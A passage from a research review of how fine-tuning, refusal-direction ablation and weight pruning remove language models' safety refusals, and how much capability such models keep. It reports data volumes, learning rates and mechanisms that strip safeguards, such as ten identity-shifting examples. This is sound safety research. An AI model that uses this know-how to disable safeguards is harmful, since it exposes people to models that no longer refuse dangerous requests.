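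The closest thing to an agent test of models that lost their refusals through fine-tuning is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave the model hacking competitions and five simulated computer networks to break into. A version with extra training in hacking did slightly better than the original on the hardest competitions, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it got hints, and a test can't detect a loss if the original model already scores zero. The researchers discuss these results for the version trained to hack, so their discussion doesn't isolate the effect of removing refusals. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. Careless fine-tuning might make such weaknesses worse, and multiple-choice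 questions don't test for them.

*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) reports a drop in performance on a small set of harmless agent tasks, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

An agent can also change in ways unrelated to ability. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with publicly available ablated versions on a forecasting task. The ablated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticising their own reasoning. Neither change would show up in an MMLU score, but an ablated model used to make decisions would be noticeably more optimistic than the original.

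No published study appears to have given the same agent the same long tasks before and after fine-tuning removed its refusals. Running 100 tasks on each version would be enough to detect a fall from 61% to 36%, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points. The tasks would have to be harmless, so that the original model attempts them, and hard enough that it completes only perhaps half, so that its score has room to fall.

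## Why refusals give way before knowledge does

Better tests might reveal more damage to a model's knowledge, but they are unlikely to show that it declines as much as refusals do. In Lermen and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning eliminated almost all refusals but barely changed MMLU accuracy. Both results came from the same training on the same model, so something must make refusals much easier to remove than knowledge.

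Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one could be true. Refusal may depend on the first few words of an answer, or on a small part of the network. Another possible reason is that the training examples teach the model no new facts.

### The opening words of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response.

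"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested the 7B chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on 330 harmful requests. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Llama's base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the same opening reduced the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned in pretraining that text which starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making those openings likely.

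Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assigned to each token in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most on the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers' explanation is that nobody writes training examples in which an assistant starts to help with a crime and then changes its mind. Reinforcement learning doesn't fix this, because a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the later text that the training would penalise.

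Fine-tuning on harmful examples pushes hardest on the first few tokens of an answer. The chat model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer very low probability and later tokens higher probability, and training has the strongest effect where the probability is lowest. After six weight updates, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of its opening tokens shifted the most.

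The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues limited changes to those probabilities. They repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest. Llama then gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The models could still learn other tasks under the penalty. When trained on arithmetic, Gemma reached about the same accuracy with the penalty as without it (63.6% and 63.3%), while Llama reached 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it.

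There are several reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation:

- Qi and colleagues tested only two 7B models. Their chat models also differ from the base models in instruction tuning, so some of the early difference may reflect a chatbot's usual manners.
- Refusal doesn't stop at the opening. When Llama's answer already contained 40 tokens of a harmful response, the model went on to give harmful content 57% of the time, so it still avoided doing so in the other 43%.
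- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful answer goes on, although they show up clearly only at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model may still recognise the harm after it has stopped acting on it.
- Developers can train refusals that reach further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found that its staged training suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly as standard training. Between tokens 20 and 100 the suppression was 2.7 times as strong.

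Qi and colleagues also trained Llama to return to refusing after it had started a harmful answer. This model stayed safer when fine-tuned on harmless tasks. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training, so shallow refusals are probably not the only weakness.

### How one decision can flip while the others hold

Some arithmetic shows why knowledge could survive a change in the opening words. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50% and rise as the event becomes more certain. Suppose a model opens its answer to some request with a refusal 98% of the time, and that fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of this opening by 8:

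before: ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9, a 98% chance of refusing
after: 3.9 − 8 = −4.1, a 1.6% chance of refusing

Later in the answer, the model has to state a fact, such as the year of a treaty. Before fine-tuning, it never reached that point because it refused first. If fine-tuning did not change the log-odds of the right year, the model gets the year right as often as it would have before.

In practice, fine-tuning that changes the first words of an answer will probably also affect the later ones somewhat. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of every correct choice later in the answer by 0.1. A model that used to get a choice right 95% of the time would then get it right 94.5% of the time. Its score on a multiple-choice test would hardly change, because the result changes only on questions where the top two options were nearly tied. But if a written answer requires 20 such choices to all be right,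 the chance of a fully correct answer falls from 36% to 32%. The early-words explanation is therefore compatible with both steady benchmark scores and a real loss in longer work.

These numbers are invented, and the size of the real spillover is an open question. Qi and colleagues found that later tokens shift less than early ones, but they measured this on harmful requests, so their finding is weak evidence about questions on algebra or treaties. The illustration also leaves out that a model uses the same weights for every token, so training can't adjust the weights for the first word without also changing them for the fiftieth. Knowledge survives only if the change in the weights has little effect on anything besides refusals.

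### A small part of the network

That would make sense if refusal used only a small part of the network. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, looked at what safety training adds in the first place. They studied the feed-forward layers, which transform the model's internal representation of each token. If W is a layer's weight matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change that safety training makes, then the layer turns an input x into

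Wx + ΔWx

before it applies any further processing. Jain and colleagues found that ΔW was small and acted mainly on unsafe inputs. For safe inputs, ΔWx was close to zero. The change was also nearly at right angles to what W already produced, so it added a new signal and left the existing ones mostly as they were. When they set the weights at points between the two versions, the model's behaviour changed mainly on unsafe inputs.

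It follows that some change to the weights would remove the refusals with almost no loss of capability. Fine-tuning won't necessarily make that change, though, and could end up at a different set of weights that also doesn't refuse. The evidence comes mostly from a very small model trained on an artificial language, in which a "refusal" was a single blank token. Jain and colleagues confirmed parts of it on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but they did so by comparing pretrained models with chat models, which differ in more than safety training.

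Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They found that about 3% of the weights matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. Without these weights, the model complied with over 90% of harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.50.

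Wei and colleagues understate the effect on ability when they call it mild. Three of the six benchmarks offer two options and the others mostly offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. A drop from 0.58 to 0.50 would erase about two fifths of the model's margin over guessing. They preserved ability better when they removed a few directions from each weight matrix instead of individual weights. One such version complied with 71% of harmful requests and still scored 0.58.

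The separation between refusal and ability is also incomplete. Some weights are used mostly for refusing, but refusal still depends on weights that the model uses for everything, because a model has to understand a request before it can tell that the request is harmful. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, without sparing the ones that ordinary tasks rely on, accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing.

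Another experiment by Wei and colleagues is a bigger problem for the idea that fine-tuning ends refusals by damaging a small region, because protecting that region mostly failed to preserve them. They froze the two thirds of the weights that mattered most for safety and fine-tuned the rest on harmless examples. With 100 examples, the model complied with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Freezing made a big difference only with ten examples. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Damage to the small region can't fully explain why fine-tuning removes refusals, though the region does explain why someone can delete them directly.

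*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, rather than weights. In each of the 13 open-weight chat models studied, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations largely controlled refusal. Models that were prevented from representing this direction stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding activation along it made models refuse harmless requests too, and a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

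Arditi and colleagues report minimal effects on other abilities, which fits the steady quality ratings of the ablated models in the Safety Gap Toolkit. But the effect on refusals varied between families, and refusal in Llama 2 evidently depends on more than that one direction. With their standard written safety instructions in place, the altered Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to only 22.6% (7B) and 4.4% (70B) of test requests, while the altered Qwen 72B did so for 78.0%.

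*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven sets of prompts that models decline or should decline, including dangerous requests, questions with missing information and requests for things a model can't do. Each set had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Blocking the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

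When Joad and colleagues blocked a direction that combined all eleven kinds of refusal, every kind became rarer. This matters for capability because noticing that a question lacks a necessary detail is a useful skill. A model altered this way might score as well as before on MMLU but make up an answer when it should ask what the user meant.

The most direct evidence against a separate safety region comes from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which compares the main directions in which weights move during harmful and helpful fine-tuning. The two sets of directions overlapped strongly, and the paper concludes that they belong to a general set that models use for learning anything.

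Arditi and colleagues' finding can still be right, because it concerns activations rather than weights. A behaviour might depend on a single direction in the activations even though fine-tuning can change that behaviour only by moving weights that many abilities share. In that case, fine-tuning would damage other abilities more than a direct edit would. Dombrowski and colleagues' fine-tuned models lost response quality and their ablated models mostly did not, which fits this pattern, although the content of the training examples could also explain the difference.

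### Examples that teach no new facts

Another explanation concerns what the training asks of the model. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the examples, and the size of the push depends on how probable the token already was. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to

1 − p

A token that the model gives a 1% probability gets a push of 0.99, while one at 90% gets a push of only 0.10. A model that can already write a harmful answer assigns fairly high probability to most of its tokens once the answer has begun. The improbable tokens are mainly the opening ones, where the assistant starts to answer instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues measured this imbalance in Llama 2.

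Yang and colleagues' models answered requests on subjects and in languages that the fine-tuning examples never covered, which also fits this explanation. The answers drew on knowledge the models already had, so fine-tuning didn't need to change it.

However, a model can lose facts to catastrophic forgetting even when fine-tuning gives it no reason to change them. The 72B Qwen model in the Safety Gap Toolkit got worse at cybersecurity questions after training on ordinary instructions, which presumably weren't meant to teach it anything false about the subject.

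Fine-tuning also keeps changing the weights after the refusals have gone. Once a model has learned to open with an answer, further training fits it more and more closely to the exact wording of the examples. This could explain why stronger training made Feng and colleagues' Ministral model much less capable but its answers hardly more unsafe. If so, much of the capability loss comes after the refusals have gone. Other explanations are possible, since stronger training also changes the weights more, and forgetting tends to grow with the size of the change.

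### Whether losing safety is ordinary forgetting

All these explanations treat refusal as special, but some researchers think it is just one more thing a model can forget. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) counters that the loss is "not adequately explained as generic catastrophic forgetting alone".

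Alssum and colleagues reasoned that if the loss is forgetting, remedies for forgetting should prevent it. They gave three pretrained models safety training, then fine-tuned them on harmless tasks with and without remedies from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. After fine-tuning on mathematics without a remedy, Llama 2 7B complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. The table gives its results with four of the six remedies they tried. Maths accuracy is the share of test problems the model solved after fine-tuning.

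| Remedy | How it works | Compliance (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| DER | Replays stored refusals and the original model's outputs | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| A-GEM | Blocks updates that would make stored refusals less likely | 0.9 | 22.6 |
| LwF | Keeps internal activations close to the original's on the new data | 2.7 | 20.4 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety | 44.8 | 23.8 |

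The success of these remedies is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. DER and A-GEM both use stored examples of refusals during fine-tuning, and training a model on refusals will make it refuse, regardless of why it stopped. LwF is more informative because it uses no safety data and only limits how far the model drifts. Refusals survived under LwF, as we would expect if general drift is what normally removes them. The EWC result is evidence against that explanation, because EWC protects the weights that matter most for the old task and yet did worst. Freezing weights similarly helped little in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

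*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding by Ung and colleagues that a model loses more safety when it is trained on a task after safety training than before it. We would expect this if later training makes a model forget what it learned earlier.

Asif and Amiri identified a small set of directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations that are associated with refusal, and tracked them over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The alignment between these directions and the activations produced by harmful requests fell from 0.91 out of 1 to 0.63, while the model's compliance rate rose from 7% to 41%. The directions also moved, and the share of the training's push that fell along them rose from 0.12 to 0.46. Asif and Amiri conclude that fine-tuning damages the particular structure behind refusal.

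The measurements show that this structure deteriorates as refusals disappear, but not that it deteriorates more than anything else, because Asif and Amiri did not track a comparable set of directions for arithmetic or grammar. If those had drifted just as far, generic forgetting would explain the results well. The directions they did track probably also carry information about the request other than refusal. An alignment of 0.91 means that these directions account for about 83% (0.91 squared) of the activation's squared length, which is a lot for one behaviour.

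The final figures in this series match those Asif and Amiri report for a training method that freezes every original weight and learns small edits to the activations. Refusals still weakened under this method. That gives their view some support, because a model can't forget how to refuse in the usual sense if nothing stored in its weights is overwritten. Ordinary LoRA training caused a similar decline in their other tests.

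Part of the disagreement is over what "catastrophic forgetting" means. Asif and Amiri reserve the term for a severe or nearly complete collapse of earlier abilities. Alssum and colleagues use it for the decline of safe behaviour under later training. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) measures forgetting by the drop in safety, so under its definition any loss of safety from further training counts as forgetting.

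### What each account predicts about capability

Refusal may fade because fine-tuning disturbs everything the model learned earlier. In that case, other abilities that the new examples don't exercise should fade too, and models that lose more of their refusals should usually lose more ability. Fine-tuning may instead damage a structure specific to refusal. A model could then lose all its refusals and little else, and any loss of ability would have a separate cause.

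Neither team tested these predictions. Alssum and colleagues measured ability only on the task each model had just been trained to do, where forgetting would not show. Asif and Amiri report scores in arithmetic, general instructions and science-style reasoning after fine-tuning, but none for the original model, so readers cannot calculate a loss.

The two accounts are also hard to tell apart. Under the forgetting account, refusals may go first because safety training came late, was brief and affected only a few tokens, while pretraining reinforced grammar and chemistry millions of times. Both accounts therefore predict that a small amount of fine-tuning causes little loss of knowledge. Researchers can distinguish them only by continuing training well past the point where the refusals have gone, or by comparing refusal with another habit that the model learned equally late, such as a preference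 for a certain format. If the forgetting account is right, the two habits should fade at about the same rate.

Results from other studies fall in between. In TamperBench, greater harmfulness was correlated with greater loss of ability, as forgetting would predict, but only weakly. The content of the training examples also matters. In Asif and Amiri's tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 36% of one set of harmful requests after LoRA training on mathematics, and with about 71% after training on a handful of harmful examples.

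The forgetting account is meant to explain only part of what happens when someone deliberately removes safety training. Alssum and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples also conflict directly with what the model learned before. A model trained on them stops refusing because the training rewards it for answering, which is ordinary learning. If it also gets worse at algebra, which the examples never mention, that loss is forgetting.

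## How the number and kind of examples affect what is kept

Fine-tuning examples weaken a model's refusals, and they can also make it less helpful on ordinary requests. Researchers have to measure the two effects separately, because the examples that remove refusals fastest don't always do the most damage to the model's other abilities.

### Harmful, identity-shifting and benign examples

In the best-known comparison of the three kinds of examples, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Llama 2-7B-Chat by full fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi, the lead author, also led the 2024 study of how refusals depend on their opening words.

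GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 5, which was given only to answers that did everything requested. This measure is stricter than a compliance rate. The last column gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, where the original model scored 8.00 out of 10.

| Training examples | Number | GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated 5 before → after (%) | Llama 2-7B-Chat, rated 5 before → after (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo on MT-Bench |
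|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 | – |
| Harmful | 50 | 1.8 → 87.0 | 0.3 → 80.3 | – |
| Harmful | 100 | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 | 7.46 |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 | 6.62 |
| Benign | about 52,000 | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 | 6.68 |

The starting percentages differ because each comparison used the standing instructions that went with its training examples.

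Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals almost as much as fine-tuning on 100, and Llama's refusals weakened no further after 50. The benign set was about 5,000 times larger than the identity-shifting set but weakened refusals much less. *Representation Noising* (2024) repeated both tests on Llama 2-7B-Chat and also found that the benign set had the smaller effect. The average harm rating rose from 1.02 to 4.2 after fine-tuning on ten identity-shifting examples, but only to 1.68 after 52,002 benign ones.

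On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 0.54 points after fine-tuning on harmful examples, 1.32 after benign examples and 1.38 after identity-shifting examples. The version trained on harmful examples was the most harmful but kept the most ability. Benign examples lowered the score more than twice as much while removing far fewer refusals. The paper's main text says that the fine-tuned models "retain sound capabilities", but its appendix calls the two larger drops non-trivial. The identity-shifting examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo down to the level of Llama 2-13B-Chat, an open-weight model that scored 6.65.

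The three versions also differed in how many examples they were trained on and how often each was repeated, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of example. But the amount of training can't by itself explain the order of the capability losses. Counting repeats, the identity-shifted version was trained on a fifth as many examples as the version trained on harmful ones, yet it lost more than twice as much capability.

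MT-Bench also has only 80 questions. If ratings vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 0.6. The two larger drops would far exceed that margin, while the drop after harmful examples could be due to chance.

Qi and colleagues also tested the version trained on 100 harmful examples on seven legal tasks, and found the reverse of what the results in the Safety Gap Toolkit would suggest. Compared with the original model, it scored 1.8 to 11.1 points lower on all four tasks with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, and 1.5 to 8.9 points higher on all three with free-form answers. When asked for court cases on a point of copyright law, it cited real ones, while the original model made up hypothetical ones. Seven tasks from a much larger benchmark can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to doubt that fine-tuning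 always hurts writing more than multiple choice.

### A hundred benign examples and five thousand

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples but kept the kind the same. The table shows their results for full fine-tuning on benign examples, as percentages averaged over two runs. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

| Model | Benign examples | Compliance | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
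|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | none | 6.2 | 68.6 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| | 100 | 75.4 | 55.0 | 75.3 | 70.4 |
| | 5,000 | 71.2 | 28.0 | 72.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | none | 7.3 | 74.3 | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| | 100 | 63.6 | 69.7 | 85.2 | 74.5 |
| | 5,000 | 57.9 | 50.6 | 77.5 | 66.3 |

Fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to remove most of the refusals. Using 5,000 removed no more, but ability kept falling. Llama lost 13.6 points on MMLU after 100 examples and another 27 by 5,000, which left it three points above guessing. The paper's abstract describes the loss after 100 examples as mild. That is fair for Qwen, which lost 4.6 points, but Llama lost nearly a third of its margin over guessing.

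The number of examples doesn't determine the loss by itself. In 2023, Yang and colleagues also used 100 examples and full fine-tuning, with harmful examples and older models. MMLU scores fell by at most half a point. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, 5,000 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 3.3 points.

The study also can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the amount of training. Every model went through its examples the same number of times, so the models with 5,000 examples also had about fifty times as much training. Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of training. A study that varied the number of different examples while holding the amount of training constant would show whether variety protects a model's capabilities or damages them more.

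Refusals don't always collapse as early as they did here. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), harmfulness barely changed with small amounts of benign data, rose steeply in a middle range and then levelled off before 10,000 examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay within a single run on 5,000 benign examples. Qwen3-8B's safety score fell from about 5 to 4 while its weights were changing fastest, then dropped below 1 as the changes slowed. Differences in the starting models and the strength of training could explain why some refusals last longer.

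Guo and colleagues also compared the loss of refusal with the loss of other recently learned abilities. They fine-tuned models on science questions or news articles, and then on 100 benign examples. Llama's science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%, much smaller changes than the rise in compliance. But both models could already answer over 90% of the science questions before the science training, so this was hardly a new skill. The news articles are a better test for Qwen, whose score on them rose from 32.1 to 39.4 with training and fell only to 37.9 after the benign examples. Qwen kept most of that gain, which suggests that refusals are unusually fragile and not merely recent, but the evidence is limited to one small gain in one model.

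Safety examples can also reduce a model's capability. Before the benign fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues gave some models extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. This lowered Llama's MMLU score by 5.6 points and Qwen's by 0.5.

### Whether more training can restore ability

In all six of Guo and colleagues' comparisons under full fine-tuning, which included models with extra safety training, MMLU scores were lower after 5,000 examples than after 100. These results give no sign that a larger set restores ability. However, they cover only the end of each run, and other experiments have found abilities that disappear and return during training.

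Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained Llama 3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence. The model's accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded while it was learning a later one.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely by teaching a model invented biographies and then fine-tuning it only on biographies of new people. When the answers to the new facts covered only part of the range of answers the model had learned, its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. The old facts never reappeared in training, so the model must have kept them throughout the collapse.

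A simplified model reproduces this pattern. Early in the fine-tuning, the internal representation of every old fact moves by about the same amount:

movement ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

α measures how much the facts' subjects have in common. If α is 0.3 and there are 100 new facts, the error they share gets a weight of 0.3, while the error specific to each one gets a weight of 1/100. The model therefore learns what the new answers have in common long before it learns the individual facts. This early learning shifts the old facts together, which hides them but doesn't erase them, because they keep their positions relative to one another. Later, learning the individual facts reverses much of this shift. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss.

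When the new answers were as varied as the old ones, recall declined slowly instead of collapsing and then recovering. Narrow data can therefore cause a large but mostly reversible loss, while broader data can cause a smaller, lasting one. This may not carry over to safety removal, since Palit and colleagues studied recall of facts, not refusals or general skills.

### Lost style and lost knowledge

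Fine-tuning examples may share features besides their subject, such as short answers, the same layout or a casual tone. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer, including the one that ends it, so it reinforces these features even if the developer cared only about the content. If 100 examples cover 100 subjects but all stop after two sentences, the model is trained on each subject only once but is trained to stop after two sentences 100 times.

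A model trained this way may answer a question about the French Revolution in two sentences and get a lower rating, even if it has forgotten nothing. The identity-shifting answers in the 2023 experiment were short and formulaic, so some of the drop on MT-Bench may come from a similar change in style. Qi and colleagues offer a related explanation for the benign examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo's original training was high-quality, so more training on an ordinary collection of instructions could easily make its answers worse. The same may have happened in the Safety Gap Toolkit. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an extreme case, in which models trained on one-letter answers gave one-letter replies to everything.

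Fine-tuning on narrow examples doesn't always lower benchmark scores. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on professional subjects or harmful data largely kept their scores on MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found no statistically detectable loss on MMLU in four model families trained on insecure code. That test had only 228 questions, and the estimated drop was about 2.3 points for two of the families, so a small loss is still possible.

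The content of the examples also seems to matter. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) tested 20 versions of GPT-4.1, each fine-tuned on a different narrow dataset. Nineteen stayed within one point of the original's 94.6% on GSM8K. The other, apparently trained on pseudoscience about food, fell to 78.4%, while two versions trained on other material about food were almost unaffected. The pseudoscience is unlikely to have taught the model anything false about arithmetic. A general change in how it approached questions is a more plausible explanation than lost knowledge, although the low score alone can't confirm that.

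The simplest way to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or only changed its style is to ask for a long, detailed answer. If the quality returns, the model kept the knowledge and had only stopped showing it by default. Checking answers for correctness, which the Safety Gap Toolkit didn't do, also helps. A bad result on either test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since the model may have trouble following the request for detail or may stop before reaching the fact.

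Zheng and colleagues used retraining as a stronger test. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about them, and finally trained it on 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the original questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 weight updates. They then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining didn't cover the people in the test, so any correct answers had to come from earlier training. The model got almost all of them right, and still got 96% right when the retraining came at the very end. An earlier paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), also found that a little further training could restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed.

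No study described here has applied this test to a model's general knowledge after safety removal. Guo and colleagues did something fairly similar. After training on 5,000 benign examples, fifty examples of refusals were enough to restore safe behaviour, but MMLU scores hardly recovered. One version of Llama scored 66.5% before the benign training, 30.6% after it, and 32.7% after the refusal examples. The MMLU loss was therefore harder to reverse than the loss of refusals, at least with this treatment. But training on refusals does little to prepare a model for multiple-choice questions. Retraining on questions in the MMLU format, about subjects outside the final test, would show how much knowledge was left.

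Llama may have kept more capability than its MMLU score of 28% suggests. The software that Guo and colleagues used normally applies first-token scoring to MMLU, but scores ARC-Easy by the probability the model assigns to the text of each option. After 5,000 examples, Llama kept only 7% of its margin over guessing on MMLU but 53% on ARC-Easy. One possible reason is that the model became bad at matching an answer to its letter. But MMLU questions are also harder, so the same loss of knowledge could lower the MMLU score more.

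A change of style is a loss for a company whose customers now get worse answers. It matters much less to a developer estimating how dangerous a model could become, because a user might get the old quality back by asking for more detail.

### How little is known about identity-shifting examples

The evidence on capability loss is weakest for identity-shifting examples, because most experiments with them measure only harmfulness. The MT-Bench score of 6.62 is the clearest figure, but it comes from one version of a model that is now several generations old. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) also measures ability after this kind of training, but only with ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

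Research on other kinds of character training gives indirect evidence. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no change in MMLU scores after fine-tuning that gave models a malicious character, while training on incorrect advice lowered scores across subjects. Giving a model a new character evidently doesn't have to reduce its knowledge. But a malicious character is different from an obedient one, and MMLU is a poor measure of the quality of written answers, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss appeared.

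Zheng and colleagues repeated the identity-shifting experiment on Llama 2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten examples cut the share of harmful requests the model resisted from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still had its safety training. It may have, but the ten refusals could also have taught it to refuse again. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's ordinary answers got worse or recovered.

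The effect on refusals can vary a lot between runs. In *LoX* (2025), a paper about a defence, the same undefended version of Mistral 7B complied with 68%, 0% and 42% of harmful requests after three separate runs of identity-shifting training. If ability varies by a similar amount, a second copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the same ten examples could have scored well above or below 6.62.

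## How training method and step size affect forgetting

Feng and colleagues' runs at three strengths showed that the same examples can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how the training uses them. Researchers who study forgetting have worked out some of the reasons. Nearly all their experiments use ordinary tasks such as coding, arithmetic and image recognition, so how far their results apply to safety removal is partly a matter of judgement.

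### Why a larger change does disproportionate damage

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that is high when its predictions are bad. Suppose a network has weights w and a low loss L on its old tasks, and fine-tuning then changes the weights by Δ. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, estimate the new loss on the old tasks with a second-order approximation:

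L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the slope of the loss at w, and H is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes in each direction. Earlier training should have left the network near a minimum of the loss, where the slope is close to zero. The middle term then nearly vanishes, and the last term accounts for most of the forgetting. Because Δ appears twice in that term, doubling Δ roughly quadruples the forgetting.

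How much a weight change raises the loss depends on its direction as well as its size. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a change of length 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss in the first direction and only 0.005 in the second. The worst case is ½λ‖Δ‖², where λ is the sharpest curvature and ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change. The actual increase is usually well below that, because a large network has very many directions and most changes move the weights only slightly along the few sharp ones.

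A safety-trained model gives harmful answers a very low probability, so its loss on harmful examples has a steep slope. A small update therefore reduces that loss roughly in proportion to the update's size. Halving the update would halve the progress towards compliance but cut the damage to old abilities to a quarter. This inference from the formula holds only for small updates, but it would help explain how a little fine-tuning can remove refusals while benchmark scores stay the same.

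Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that if fine-tuning keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the original, the loss of safety is at most that distance multiplied by the model's local sensitivity. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be smaller. Their experiments used ordinary instructions as a stand-in for safety data.

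The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the number of passes through the examples sets how many steps there are. If n steps of length η all point the same way, the weights move a distance of nη, and the damage is proportional to n²η². If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the damage is proportional to nη². Doubling the learning rate quadruples the damage in both cases, while doubling the number of passes multiplies it by between two and four. Later passes often add less than this, because the slope of the loss flattens as the model fits the examples.

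The learning rate has a consistent effect on refusals across experiments. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model still refused almost everything after LoRA training, but it usually complied when trained with a larger learning rate. Extra passes have a less regular effect. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks, safety generally got worse over the first two passes and then improved. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as at the start.

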